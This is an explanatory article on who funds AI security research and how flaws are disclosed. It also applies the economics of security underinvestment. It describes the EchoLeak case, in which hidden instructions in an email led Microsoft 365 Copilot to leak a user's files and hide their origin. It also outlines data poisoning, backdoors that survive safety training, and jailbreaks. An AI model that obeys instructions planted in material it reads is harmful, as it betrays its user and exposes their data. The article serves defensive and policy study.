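# Who funds security research on AI systems, and how the flaws it finds are disclosed

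## What is AI-specific security research?

AI-specific security research studies attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or processes input, and defences against those attacks. It overlaps with ordinary computer security, which deals with bugs in program code, stolen passwords and badly configured servers, but the weaknesses it studies are in the model itself. Academics mostly call the field adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that more than 11,000 preprints on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

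In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. They called it EchoLeak. An attacker could make Copilot leak a user's data by sending that user an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Copilot scanned the inbox in the background, read the email, followed the instructions, pulled sensitive material out of internal files and hid where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and says it affected no customers.

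A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them, but no line of Copilot's code instructed it to follow commands from strangers. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that no existing defence gave full protection, and they suggested that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, similarly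 told Goldman that Microsoft had tried and failed to block the attack at several points, and that a lasting fix would require redesigning the models or the applications around them.

Goldman's article describes EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself towards a goal. That may be right, but the attack was not entirely new. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those products came from different companies, so the common cause is the way they use language models rather than a coding mistake.

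A deeper difference from the rest of computer security is the lack of proofs. Modern cryptography often comes with a proof that, under stated conditions, an attacker cannot succeed. Vassilev and colleagues write that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and mathematicians have begun to prove limits on how well some popular defences can ever work. So people adopt defences that seem strong when published, but these often turn out to be weak against attacks their designers had not thought of. Hardening a model can also make it less accurate on normal inputs, a drawback that software patches don't usually have. Without a proof, a serious attempt to break a defence is the best evidence of whether it works, which is why so much of the research consists of attacks.

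### What the attacker gains

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by features that include the type of system, the stage of the model's life cycle, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's gain. The attacker's gain is the most useful of these for understanding why anyone would pay for defences.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gives a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In well-known demonstrations, models classified stop signs as speed-limit signs and identified people wearing particular glasses as someone else.

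In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data. Controlling even a small part of the data is sometimes enough to make the model worse in general or change its answers on one subject, for instance so that a coding assistant suggests insecure code. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and extra safety training, so a company that adapts somebody else's model can inherit one.

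Extraction attacks take information from an AI system, about either its training data or the model itself. An attacker may recover personal details that the model memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and larger models are more prone to this. A milder attack reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that is harmful if the data came from an HIV clinic. Attackers can also use queries to learn about a model's design and parameters, or to build an imitation that performs about as well. They often build the imitation to help them attack the original, because knowing a model's internals lets them prepare stronger attacks.

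In a prompt injection attack, an outsider gains control over someone else's AI assistant by planting text in material the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. The assistant then follows the instructions in that text against its user's wishes. It may leak files, as in EchoLeak, falsify a summary, or carry out a different task from the one the user set. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include text that users type in themselves.

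A jailbreak gets a model to give the user something its developer has forbidden. The attacker is the user, and the victim, if there is one, is whoever the output harms. Older taxonomies had no good category for this because they sorted attacks by whether a system stopped working, worked wrongly or leaked secrets, and from the user's point of view a jailbroken chatbot may do none of these. NIST added a separate category for generative models, "misuse enablement".

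These classes can be combined. A jailbreak can be part of a prompt injection, and a poisoned model can contain a trigger that works as a jailbreak. Attacks can also do more harm when the model can act. Planted text can make a chatbot write something false, but it can make an agent with access to a mailbox or a code interpreter send out data or run an attacker's program.

### Security of AI, AI for security, and guarding the weights

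In budgets and headlines, "AI security" refers to at least three activities, so adding up the money without separating them gives the wrong total.

Security of AI means protecting AI systems from attack, and the attacks just described are the part specific to AI. AI for security means using AI to find or fix weaknesses in other software. Vassilev and colleagues mention it only briefly, suggesting that defenders could adopt such tools so that people who misuse AI models find fewer holes to exploit. These tools may be very valuable, but finding a thousand bugs in a web browser doesn't stop a model from following instructions in a hostile email.

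The remaining activity is guarding a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief would most likely use ordinary means, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server or a bribed employee, and the defences are those that any company with a valuable file needs. A rival could also obtain the model by reconstructing it through queries. That attack exploits how the model processes input, so studying it is AI-specific research, while studying how someone could break into the data centre and take the file is not. NIST draws the same boundary, leaving attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

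The boundary is less useful to someone defending a real product. Gruss described EchoLeak as a chain of vulnerabilities, in which a model obeyed the wrong text and an application then let the data out. Vassilev and colleagues themselves point to studies of real-world cases which suggest that defenders do best to treat data, models, software and networks together. The distinction still matters for tracking funding, because a company can truthfully report money spent on protecting model weights, or on AI that scans code, as AI security spending, even though that work produces almost no knowledge of why models follow planted instructions.

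### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The terms for what researchers find are just as unsettled. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to define their terms before comparing twelve systems for reporting problems with AI. The comparison was groundwork for a shared reporting form.

*Flaw* is the broadest term. It means any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy, written or unwritten, concerning safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is harmed. An *incident* is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Longpre and colleagues define *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word *hazard*, while security people use *vulnerability*, usually in the narrower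 sense of a weakness that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security policy.

EchoLeak was a flaw and a vulnerability, but it was never an incident if Microsoft is right that no customers were affected. By contrast, a chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has a flaw and presents a hazard, but a security team may not see a vulnerability because nobody has attacked anything. If a child takes that dose, there is an incident.

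The distinction matters because most reporting channels accept only some kinds of report. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google's forms for outside researchers accept vulnerabilities, as does one of OpenAI's, while another OpenAI form accepts safety incidents. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, asks for security incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Google also distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, of which its vulnerability programme accepts three, and it sends reports of content violations elsewhere.

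The word a finder uses for a problem can therefore determine whether the report reaches an engineer, a content moderator or nobody. It also affects the statistics, because a count of incidents would leave out EchoLeak and a count of vulnerabilities would leave out the wrong dose. Anyone who cites either count as a measure of how insecure AI is should say which one they are using.

### From private report to public notice

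The security industry has settled routines for handling vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme brought together people from industry, government, law and academia to ask how far those routines could also handle AI. Most participants wanted researchers, security staff and AI organisations to experiment actively with extending existing processes. The routines suit AI imperfectly because they assume that somebody can write and ship a fix, but they are what the field has, and EchoLeak was handled through them.

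Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the basic routine, the finder reports a flaw privately and the vendor gets time to fix it before the public hears about it. Aim found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and finished in time for Aim to publish on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very much on the high side. He attributed the delay partly to novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Aim published in the hope that other vendors with similar weaknesses "will wake up". Because it held back its research until the fix was complete, users of any similar product had no warning during those months.

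A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. According to the record, reproduced in the public database GCVE (2025), Microsoft assigned the number itself, reserved it in April and published the entry in June. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST scored it at 7.5 in its National Vulnerability Database because it assumed less damage beyond the leak itself. CISA recorded no exploitation. The entry lists no affected version because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install.

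The entry now lists EchoLeak under "injection", a general category for software that fails to neutralise special elements in what it passes on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed it under "command injection" in August 2025. Neither label indicates that the flaw involves a model following instructions written in polite English.

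A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between finders and several vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Aim could deal with Microsoft directly because its finding concerned one company's product. Gruss's larger worry was that the same weakness might affect agents built with tools from Anthropic or Salesforce. Without a coordinator, a finder with that kind of result would have to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers are much less aware of CERT/CC and similar bodies than software security experts are.

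A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Some companies run theirs through a specialist platform, as Anthropic does with HackerOne and OpenAI does with Bugcrowd. A report outside the scope may earn nothing, however serious the problem. If a programme receives few reports, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Vassilev and colleagues list bounties, automated tests and expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as ways to measure how vulnerable a model is. They caution that current methods may miss flaws that somebody with more time, resources or luck would find.

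## Why might companies do less of this research than society needs?

Companies may do too little of this research for two economic reasons. When a company decides how much to spend on defences, it counts the harm it would suffer and the sales it would gain. It leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others, so it will spend less than society would like if strangers would suffer most of the harm. It will also spend too little if rivals can copy the defence for free. A published defence is a public good, meaning that many people can use it without using it up and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Economists call the result underprovision, which means that people produce less of something than would be worth its cost to everyone affected.

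The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity, meaning that even careful managers may spend less than society needs. This argument is older than modern AI and comes mostly from work on ordinary computer security.

### Who pays when security fails

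The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson began *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they would bear the losses and so spent more effectively.

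Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He used an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which attackers take over thousands of private computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop somebody from using that machine against Amazon. Similarly, an AI developer has good reason to stop a model from giving away the company's secrets, but less reason to stop it from writing a letter that one stranger will use to defraud another.

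Pressure to release products early adds to the problem. In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to a competitor is hard, so a company that enters early can win most of the market. Anderson argued that this makes "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. Platform sellers also need other companies to build applications on their platforms, and strict security makes that harder. For example, an AI agent that asks permission before every action is probably safer, but it is also harder to build on.

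### Free riding, and when it matters

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian modeled a system whose security depends on the efforts of several parties. Each party chooses how much effort to make, at a constant cost per unit, and benefits if the system works. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The outcome depends on how the parties' efforts combine, and Varian worked through three cases using the example of a city wall.

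In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's work. Each party stops working when the benefit it gets from one more unit of effort falls to the cost of that unit. This happens when *vP′* = *c*, where *v* is the value of success to that party, *P′* is the increase in the probability of success from one more unit, and *c* is the cost of the unit. Other people's work counts as much as one's own, so the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. The socially best amount of effort is higher because it counts everyone's benefits. Suppose five identical developers each value success at 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. They stop when *P′* falls to 1, but it would be best for society if they continued until it fell to one fifth. If more such developers join, total effort stays the same while the socially best amount rises.

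In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Varian found that, as in the total-effort case, only one party builds a wall, and makes it lower than society needs.

In the **weakest link** case, only the smallest effort matters, just as an enemy climbs a wall at its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than their neighbours. If the parties are identical, the costs and benefits of raising the whole wall grow together, and there need be no shortfall. They could still get stuck at a low level, since each is content to match the others, but Varian thought the highest of these outcomes likely because everyone prefers it. If the parties differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everybody. Adding parties with different costs then tends to make the system less secure.

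Security research on AI includes work of each type. Inventing a defence resembles the best-shot case, since every developer can adopt the best published method. Looking for flaws is closer to total effort. Keeping dangerous output away from the public is closer to the weakest link, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another.

Varian found that identical parties do enough work in the weakest-link case, but he counted only the benefits to those parties. If outsiders benefit too, even identical developers will do too little. For example, if five developers gain 1 each and outsiders gain 5 in total, society would want effort to continue until *P′* reached one half, but the developers would still stop when it reached 1.

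Anderson gave a reason why research that everyone can use is especially important. If a product has a million bugs, and in a year a well-funded defender finds 100,000 of them while a lone attacker finds one, the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. One solution is a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, as a better compiler might remove every instance of a common memory error. For language models, the equivalent would be a reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. Every developer would want it, but its inventor would have trouble charging them for it.

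### A defence that costs 10

This made-up example shows how the two ideas combine. Suppose a defence costs 10 to develop and works for any developer that adopts it. Five equal developers would gain 3 each, or 15 together, and users and third parties would gain another 25. The total benefit of 40 is more than the cost of 10, so somebody should develop the defence.

No developer will fund the research alone, since it would pay 10 to gain 3. If all five share the cost, each pays 2 and comes out ahead by 1. But each would do better still by staying out and using the published result for free. If one developer leaves, the other four pay 2.5 each and still come out ahead by 0.5. If a second leaves, the remaining three would together pay 10 to gain 9, so they stop. A consortium of four can therefore survive with one free rider, because each member knows that the project would collapse if it left.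 In practice, the developers would also have to agree on which of them doesn't pay.

A single company would pay for all of the research if it were big enough. It would need to gain more than 10, which means more than two thirds of the developers' joint gain of 15.

If the developers' joint gain were 8 rather than 15, perhaps because customers hardly notice the improvement, even a consortium of all five would not fund the defence, because it costs 10. The defence would still be worth 33 to everyone affected, more than three times its cost. Cooperation can solve free riding among the companies, but it can't make them count benefits that go to other people. Getting the defence funded would then take a customer willing to pay, a law, or a funder with different aims.

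### How much would one company spend?

Security spending is usually a matter of degree, and the standard model of it comes from two accounting scholars at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has something to protect. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability of success to *S*(*z*, *v*), with diminishing returns. The company chooses *z* to maximise

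[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

which means that it stops when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb then proved that, for two broad classes of function *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss and is often far less. In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000 and the company should spend $100,000, or 25%.

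This ceiling applies to the loss that the company bears. If it bears only a fifth of the loss to society, it would spend at most a fifth of 37%, or about 7% of the social loss. The actual amount can be much lower. In the $400,000 example, the company would count only $80,000 of the loss and, under the same formula, spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. The relative gap is smaller when the loss is larger. For a $40 million loss, the formula gives spending of $1.9 million if the whole loss is counted and about $800,000 if the company counts only its fifth.

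The 37% limit doesn't always hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and in which the best investment can be as high as 50%. A company bearing a fifth of the loss would then spend up to 10% of the social loss, so the earlier point still holds. The situations that Gordon and Loeb left out matter more. They assumed that security spending has no extra fixed costs, whereas the defence in the previous example is available only for a lump sum of 10. They also excluded catastrophic losses. Their model is better suited to a company deciding how carefully to guard its product than to one deciding whether to start a research programme.

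Another of Gordon and Loeb's results suggests that a company can be right to spend little. In one of the two classes of function they studied, very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the best decision is to spend little or nothing on them. In one example, spending is worthwhile only if the initial probability of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. The right amount depends on how much each dollar reduces the loss, so a company that spends little on prompt injection may have concluded that the available defences don't work well enough. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of a market failure. But Gordon and Loeb took the effectiveness of each dollar as given, and the purpose of research is to improve it. Those improvements often benefit every developer at once, which encourages free riding.

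### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

Companies would have more reason to invest if customers paid extra for secure products, but customers can only do that if they can tell which products are secure. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the market for second-hand cars to show what can happen when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so selling any car could make both sides better off. Only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops, the better cars leave the market and the average quality drops too. As a result, no cars sell at any price.

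In Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad, a seller of good cars raises the average quality, and the benefit goes mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that makes its model harder to hijack may have the same problem if customers judge AI assistants as a category, because its work also improves the reputation of its competitors' assistants. Buyers of AI security are worse off than Akerlof's car buyers, because without proofs of security even the seller may not know how secure the product is, so honesty alone would not solve the problem.

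Akerlof listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers avoid that brand next time. Independent evaluation is another possible remedy, but Anderson warned that its reliability depends on who pays for it. When the US government tested products that it would rely on itself, the evaluator wanted accurate results. Under later schemes the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient one.

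### Limited liability, racing and embarrassment

Courts can make companies pay for harm they cause others, but a company can't pay more than it has. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. If a company could pay at most $50 billion and its product had a 1% chance of causing $125 billion of damage (Friedman's figure for Hurricane Katrina), the expected loss to society would be $1.25 billion, but the company would expect to pay at most $0.5 billion. It would gain nothing financially from reducing the possible damage from $125 billion to $60 billion, because either would bankrupt it.

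This applies only to very large disasters. Microsoft could easily have paid for a leak through EchoLeak. For everyday harm, the bigger difficulty is that companies may never become liable at all. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that some harms from AI are so diffuse that it may be hard to hold any one company responsible. In Varian's analysis, making the party with the lowest costs pay for failures is enough in the total-effort case, but in the weakest-link case a court generally has to set a standard of due care and penalise whoever falls below it. That standard is hard to define for prompt injection while no complete defence exists.

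Friedman proposes that other leading AI companies should cover catastrophic damages that the responsible company can't pay. Each would then have a stake in its rivals' safety and a reason to share defences. In the worked example, developers would then count part of the 25 in their own calculations. Friedman writes about catastrophes and tools for keeping AI behaviour under control, but the same economics apply to a defence that companies can share. He concedes that his scheme would achieve little if courts rarely found the responsible company liable.

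Competition can also lead a company to spend less on safety and security than it otherwise would. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, described how this happens. One company cuts this spending to release sooner. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. They end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products. Security research seems especially exposed to this pressure because the people who can find flaws in a model are often people who could help build the next one.

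Askell and colleagues presented this as a pessimistic scenario, in which coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Sometimes the advantage is smaller, and latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies also race to market without abandoning safety, most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive for them. So the race is a serious problem mainly where those pressures are weak.

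Finally, publishing research on its own product can embarrass a company. If it publishes a working attack on its own assistant, rivals can use the paper to win customers, even if their assistants have the same flaw. The company alone gets the bad publicity for findings that everyone can learn from. An outside firm has the opposite incentive, because finding a flaw in a famous product is good publicity. Fear of embarrassment may not reduce the amount of research very much, since a company can study an attack, fix its own product and say nothing. But the public then loses the benefit of other developers using the findings. The embarrassment may also be smaller than managers fear. Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the relation between safety failures and reputation is not straightforward, and some customers might take openness as a sign of competence.

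### Why the market might do better than this

Companies in most industries do invest in making their products safe, often for selfish reasons, though this argument alone would imply that they don't. AI companies have some of the same reasons.

The most important incentive for companies to do this research is that many of their customers are businesses. If an assistant leaks a law firm's files, the firm suffers and can switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues note that when buyers know how safe a product is, they pay less for unsafe ones, so the seller treats the buyers' losses as its own. In the worked example, a developer that gains 3 from the defence could pay for all of it alone if it received, as extra revenue, a little over 7 of the 25 that others gain. Business customers are also better placed than consumers to avoid the market for lemons, because they can hire testers, ask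 for guarantees and refuse to renew a contract.

Customers will mostly pay for protection of their own data and for features they can check. Anderson observed that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers because doing so is less likely to get them fired. A large customer's security questionnaire may therefore lead it to choose a better-known vendor rather than a better product.

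A dominant company needs less help from its customers. If one firm received 70% of the developers' joint gain of 15, it would get 10.5 from a defence that cost 10, and would pay for it even if all its rivals copied the result. Likewise, in Varian's total-effort case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work. Free riding is then unfair to the dominant company, but the public still gets the defence. Askell and colleagues add that a leader far ahead of its competitors has less reason to trade safety for speed. A company with no competitors is different because its customers cannot switch to another supplier.

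In the example, the defence either exists or doesn't. When companies can choose how much research to do, even a dominant company does only the amount that is best for itself. It receives 70% of the developers' gain and none of anyone else's, so it takes into account 10.5 of the 40 in total benefit, or about a quarter.

A cleverer solution is for an independent security vendor to develop the defence for 10 and sell it to all five developers for 2.5 each. The vendor makes a profit of 2.5, each developer still gains 0.5, and a developer that doesn't pay doesn't get the defence. The vendor could also sell to users, which would help in the version where the developers gain only 8. Vendors also have a reason to publicise attacks, because a frightening attack brings in customers. Aim Security, for example, had nothing to lose if EchoLeak embarrassed Microsoft.

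But a vendor can sell only what it can withhold from those who don't pay. It can charge for a filter that inspects whatever a model reads. It can hardly charge for a published training method, and it can't redesign another company's model. If the lasting fix for prompt injection is a redesign, as Aim's co-founder thought, filter vendors would lose business once models were redesigned. Their customers also have to judge whether the filter works, so the lemons problem applies here too.

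The reply is therefore strongest for research that protects particular products, where the customer bears the loss and the seller can charge for the improvement. It is weaker for basic research, whose results spread to everyone.

### Which attacks does the argument fit?

The entries below compare the classes of attack. They are judgements based on how each attack works, not measurements of losses.

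| Attack | Who bears the loss? | Can a developer keep the defence private? | Does the flaw transfer between developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Whoever relies on the model's answer, sometimes bystanders | Partly: a hardened model, yes; a general training method is harder to keep secret | Often, between similar models |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | The developer, companies that adapt its model, and their users | Yes for checks on its own data; no for cleaning a public dataset | Yes, if developers share data or a base model |
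| Extraction of training data | The people whose details are in the data | Mostly | The method often does; the exposed records differ |
| Copying a model through queries | Mainly the developer | Yes | The method may; the loss stays with each developer |
| Prompt injection | Users, their employers and people named in their files | Yes for filters; hardly for a general redesign | Yes, very often |
| Jailbreaks | Whoever the output harms, usually an outsider | Yes for filters; less so for training methods | Often |

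The argument that companies do too little research is weakest for model copying. The developer has a strong reason to pay for a defence, because copying takes its own property and it can keep the defence to itself. Copying can also harm others, because attackers can use a copy to prepare attacks on the original, but the developer probably has enough incentive to fund most of the useful work.

A company's incentive to prevent evasion, in which attackers craft inputs to fool a model, depends on the application. A bank whose fraud detector fails loses its own money, so it will demand a better one. If someone fools a car's vision system, pedestrians may be hurt too, and the manufacturer's incentives then depend on courts and regulators. Basic research on why models are so easy to fool would help all these companies, so each has a reason to let others fund it.

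A developer's incentive to check for poisoned data depends on who else uses the data. It will check data that only it uses, but when a large public dataset needs cleaning, each developer can hope that another will do it, since everyone who uses the dataset benefits. Companies that adapt someone else's model also depend on checks that they may not be able to repeat.

Companies may do too little research on attacks that extract training data because the harm often falls on people outside the business. The people whose phone numbers or medical details a model has memorised are often not the developer's customers, and may never learn that anything leaked. Unless a privacy regulator or a court gets involved, the developer has little reason to consider their loss.

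Companies have good reason to protect individual products against prompt injection, because business customers suffer directly when somebody hijacks their assistant, and vendors can sell them filters. The argument that companies will do too little research still applies to a general remedy, because the weakness is common to many products, the remedy would be easy to share, and any one developer would receive only part of the benefit.

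The argument is strongest for jailbreaks that harm outsiders. In these cases the customer is the attacker, whereas in most other attacks the paying customer wants the attack stopped as much as the defender does. Other customers may also dislike the defence because it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Market demand can therefore push a developer towards weaker protection. Reputation, regulation and the developer's conscience push the other way, but one careful company can't solve the problem because a determined user can move to the least protected capable model.

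## Does the evidence show that companies underinvest?

The evidence shows that many companies do little about attacks on AI, but it doesn't establish that they spend too little. The economic argument predicts that companies will stop spending while another dollar would still save society more than a dollar. Researchers have mostly measured whether companies know about these attacks and have any defences, which is easier than measuring what another dollar would save. They have also mostly asked companies that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers, while the argument is chiefly about the developers whose research everyone else could copy.

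### What practitioners say they do

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations in 11 industries, including engineers who built machine-learning systems and security staff who would respond to an attack. Most organisations concentrated on traditional software security and lacked the tools or knowledge to protect their models, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of the study. They worried most about data poisoning, probably because Twitter users had taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reports that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust, meaning hard to fool.

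Some interviewees assumed that somebody else had handled security. They expected large organisations to have tested their machine-learning libraries thoroughly before releasing them, and customers of cloud providers expected the providers to take care of security. These engineers may have been relying on work that nobody had done, in which case they were not free riding, since a free rider relies on work that someone else has done.

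Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, tried to find out why companies had so few defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, or considered doing so, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. Employers gave them no reason to learn about the subject, and there was little to learn from except research papers. They couldn't judge how much risk their own models faced. Often nobody was specifically responsible for defending the models, and the machine-learning and security teams hardly talked to each other. Ready-to-use defences were also hard to find.

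These interviews can show that such barriers exist, but not how common they are, which Mink and colleagues did not try to measure. Many of the interviewees also built models that few people would bother to attack, such as ones that forecast sales, predicted a postal service's finances or classified oil and gas reserves. A few interviewees, including one at a bank and one who handled classified military data, worked on more tempting targets.

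The barriers also differ from those in the economic argument. A company that doesn't realize it would save money by defending its model is making a mistake, which training might correct. Under the economic argument, even a well-informed company would spend too little. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers a little support for the ignorance explanation. In its survey of 12 professionals, those who had studied security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning (*p* = 0.017), but there was no significant link between concern and having studied machine learning (*p* = 0.101). With so few people and several such tests, this is weak evidence.

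Newer and larger surveys suggest that more companies now check their AI tools. *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, a chapter of the World Economic Forum's yearly outlook, reports that the share of organisations assessing the security of these tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so once, while about a third had no process for checking them before deployment. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Such a group probably pays more attention to security than the average business.

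Ordinary businesses in Britain do less to secure AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 350 businesses in early 2024, the *AI Cyber Security Survey*. Of the 239 that already used AI, 40% had security practices specific to it and 47% had none. The 40% may be too high, because among businesses that had such practices or planned to, 29% couldn't say what the practices were, and some named login or password protection.

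In late 2025, DSIT surveyed 2,112 businesses for a broader study, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and that only 24% of those had practices to manage its security risks. This does not show a fall from the earlier survey's 40%, because that survey deliberately included many larger businesses and did not claim to be representative. The later survey used a representative sample, and its 24% includes businesses that were only considering AI.

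Banks have more reason than most companies to secure their AI systems, because their own money is at stake. Yet in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), practitioners in finance said that security for the AI itself was missing, and 35.7% reported direct encounters with threats such as evasion or data poisoning. If those reports are accurate, some companies neglect the problem even where they would bear much of the loss. This suggests that the cause is ignorance or a lack of good defences more than externalities.

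None of these surveys measures research. A company can review its AI tools every month without learning anything that would help another company stop prompt injection. The surveys are better evidence about demand, because they show that many customers have only recently begun to ask whether their AI tools are secure, and many others still don't ask.

### When doing little is sensible

A company may be right to ignore these attacks. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models. They use a simple model of the costs to show that, if attacks are rare, a robust model's extra mistakes on normal inputs can cost more than the attacks would have.

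Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a robust one has accuracy *A* − *z*, and a fraction *p* of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model resists every attack, though it still makes its usual share of mistakes on those inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

*z* < *pA*

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. This threshold leaves out the extra computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to over 1,000 times as much for the robust model. Their assumptions about which attacks succeed also favour the robust model, so the real case for it is weaker than this calculation suggests.

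They then point out that a successful attack often costs more than an ordinary error. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, and a court can make them, but a criminal who tricks the model may already have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs *k* times as much, the condition becomes *z* < *kpA*/(1 − *p* + *kp*). The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that would still be worth accepting if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and training costs nothing extra.

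| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

The same reasoning therefore implies that a company should not protect its sales forecasts and that a lender with many hostile customers should accept a much less accurate model to gain robustness. Raff and colleagues agree that robust models make sense in cases like the lender's. In other cases they prefer cheaper remedies outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures showing that nobody has tampered with the training data.

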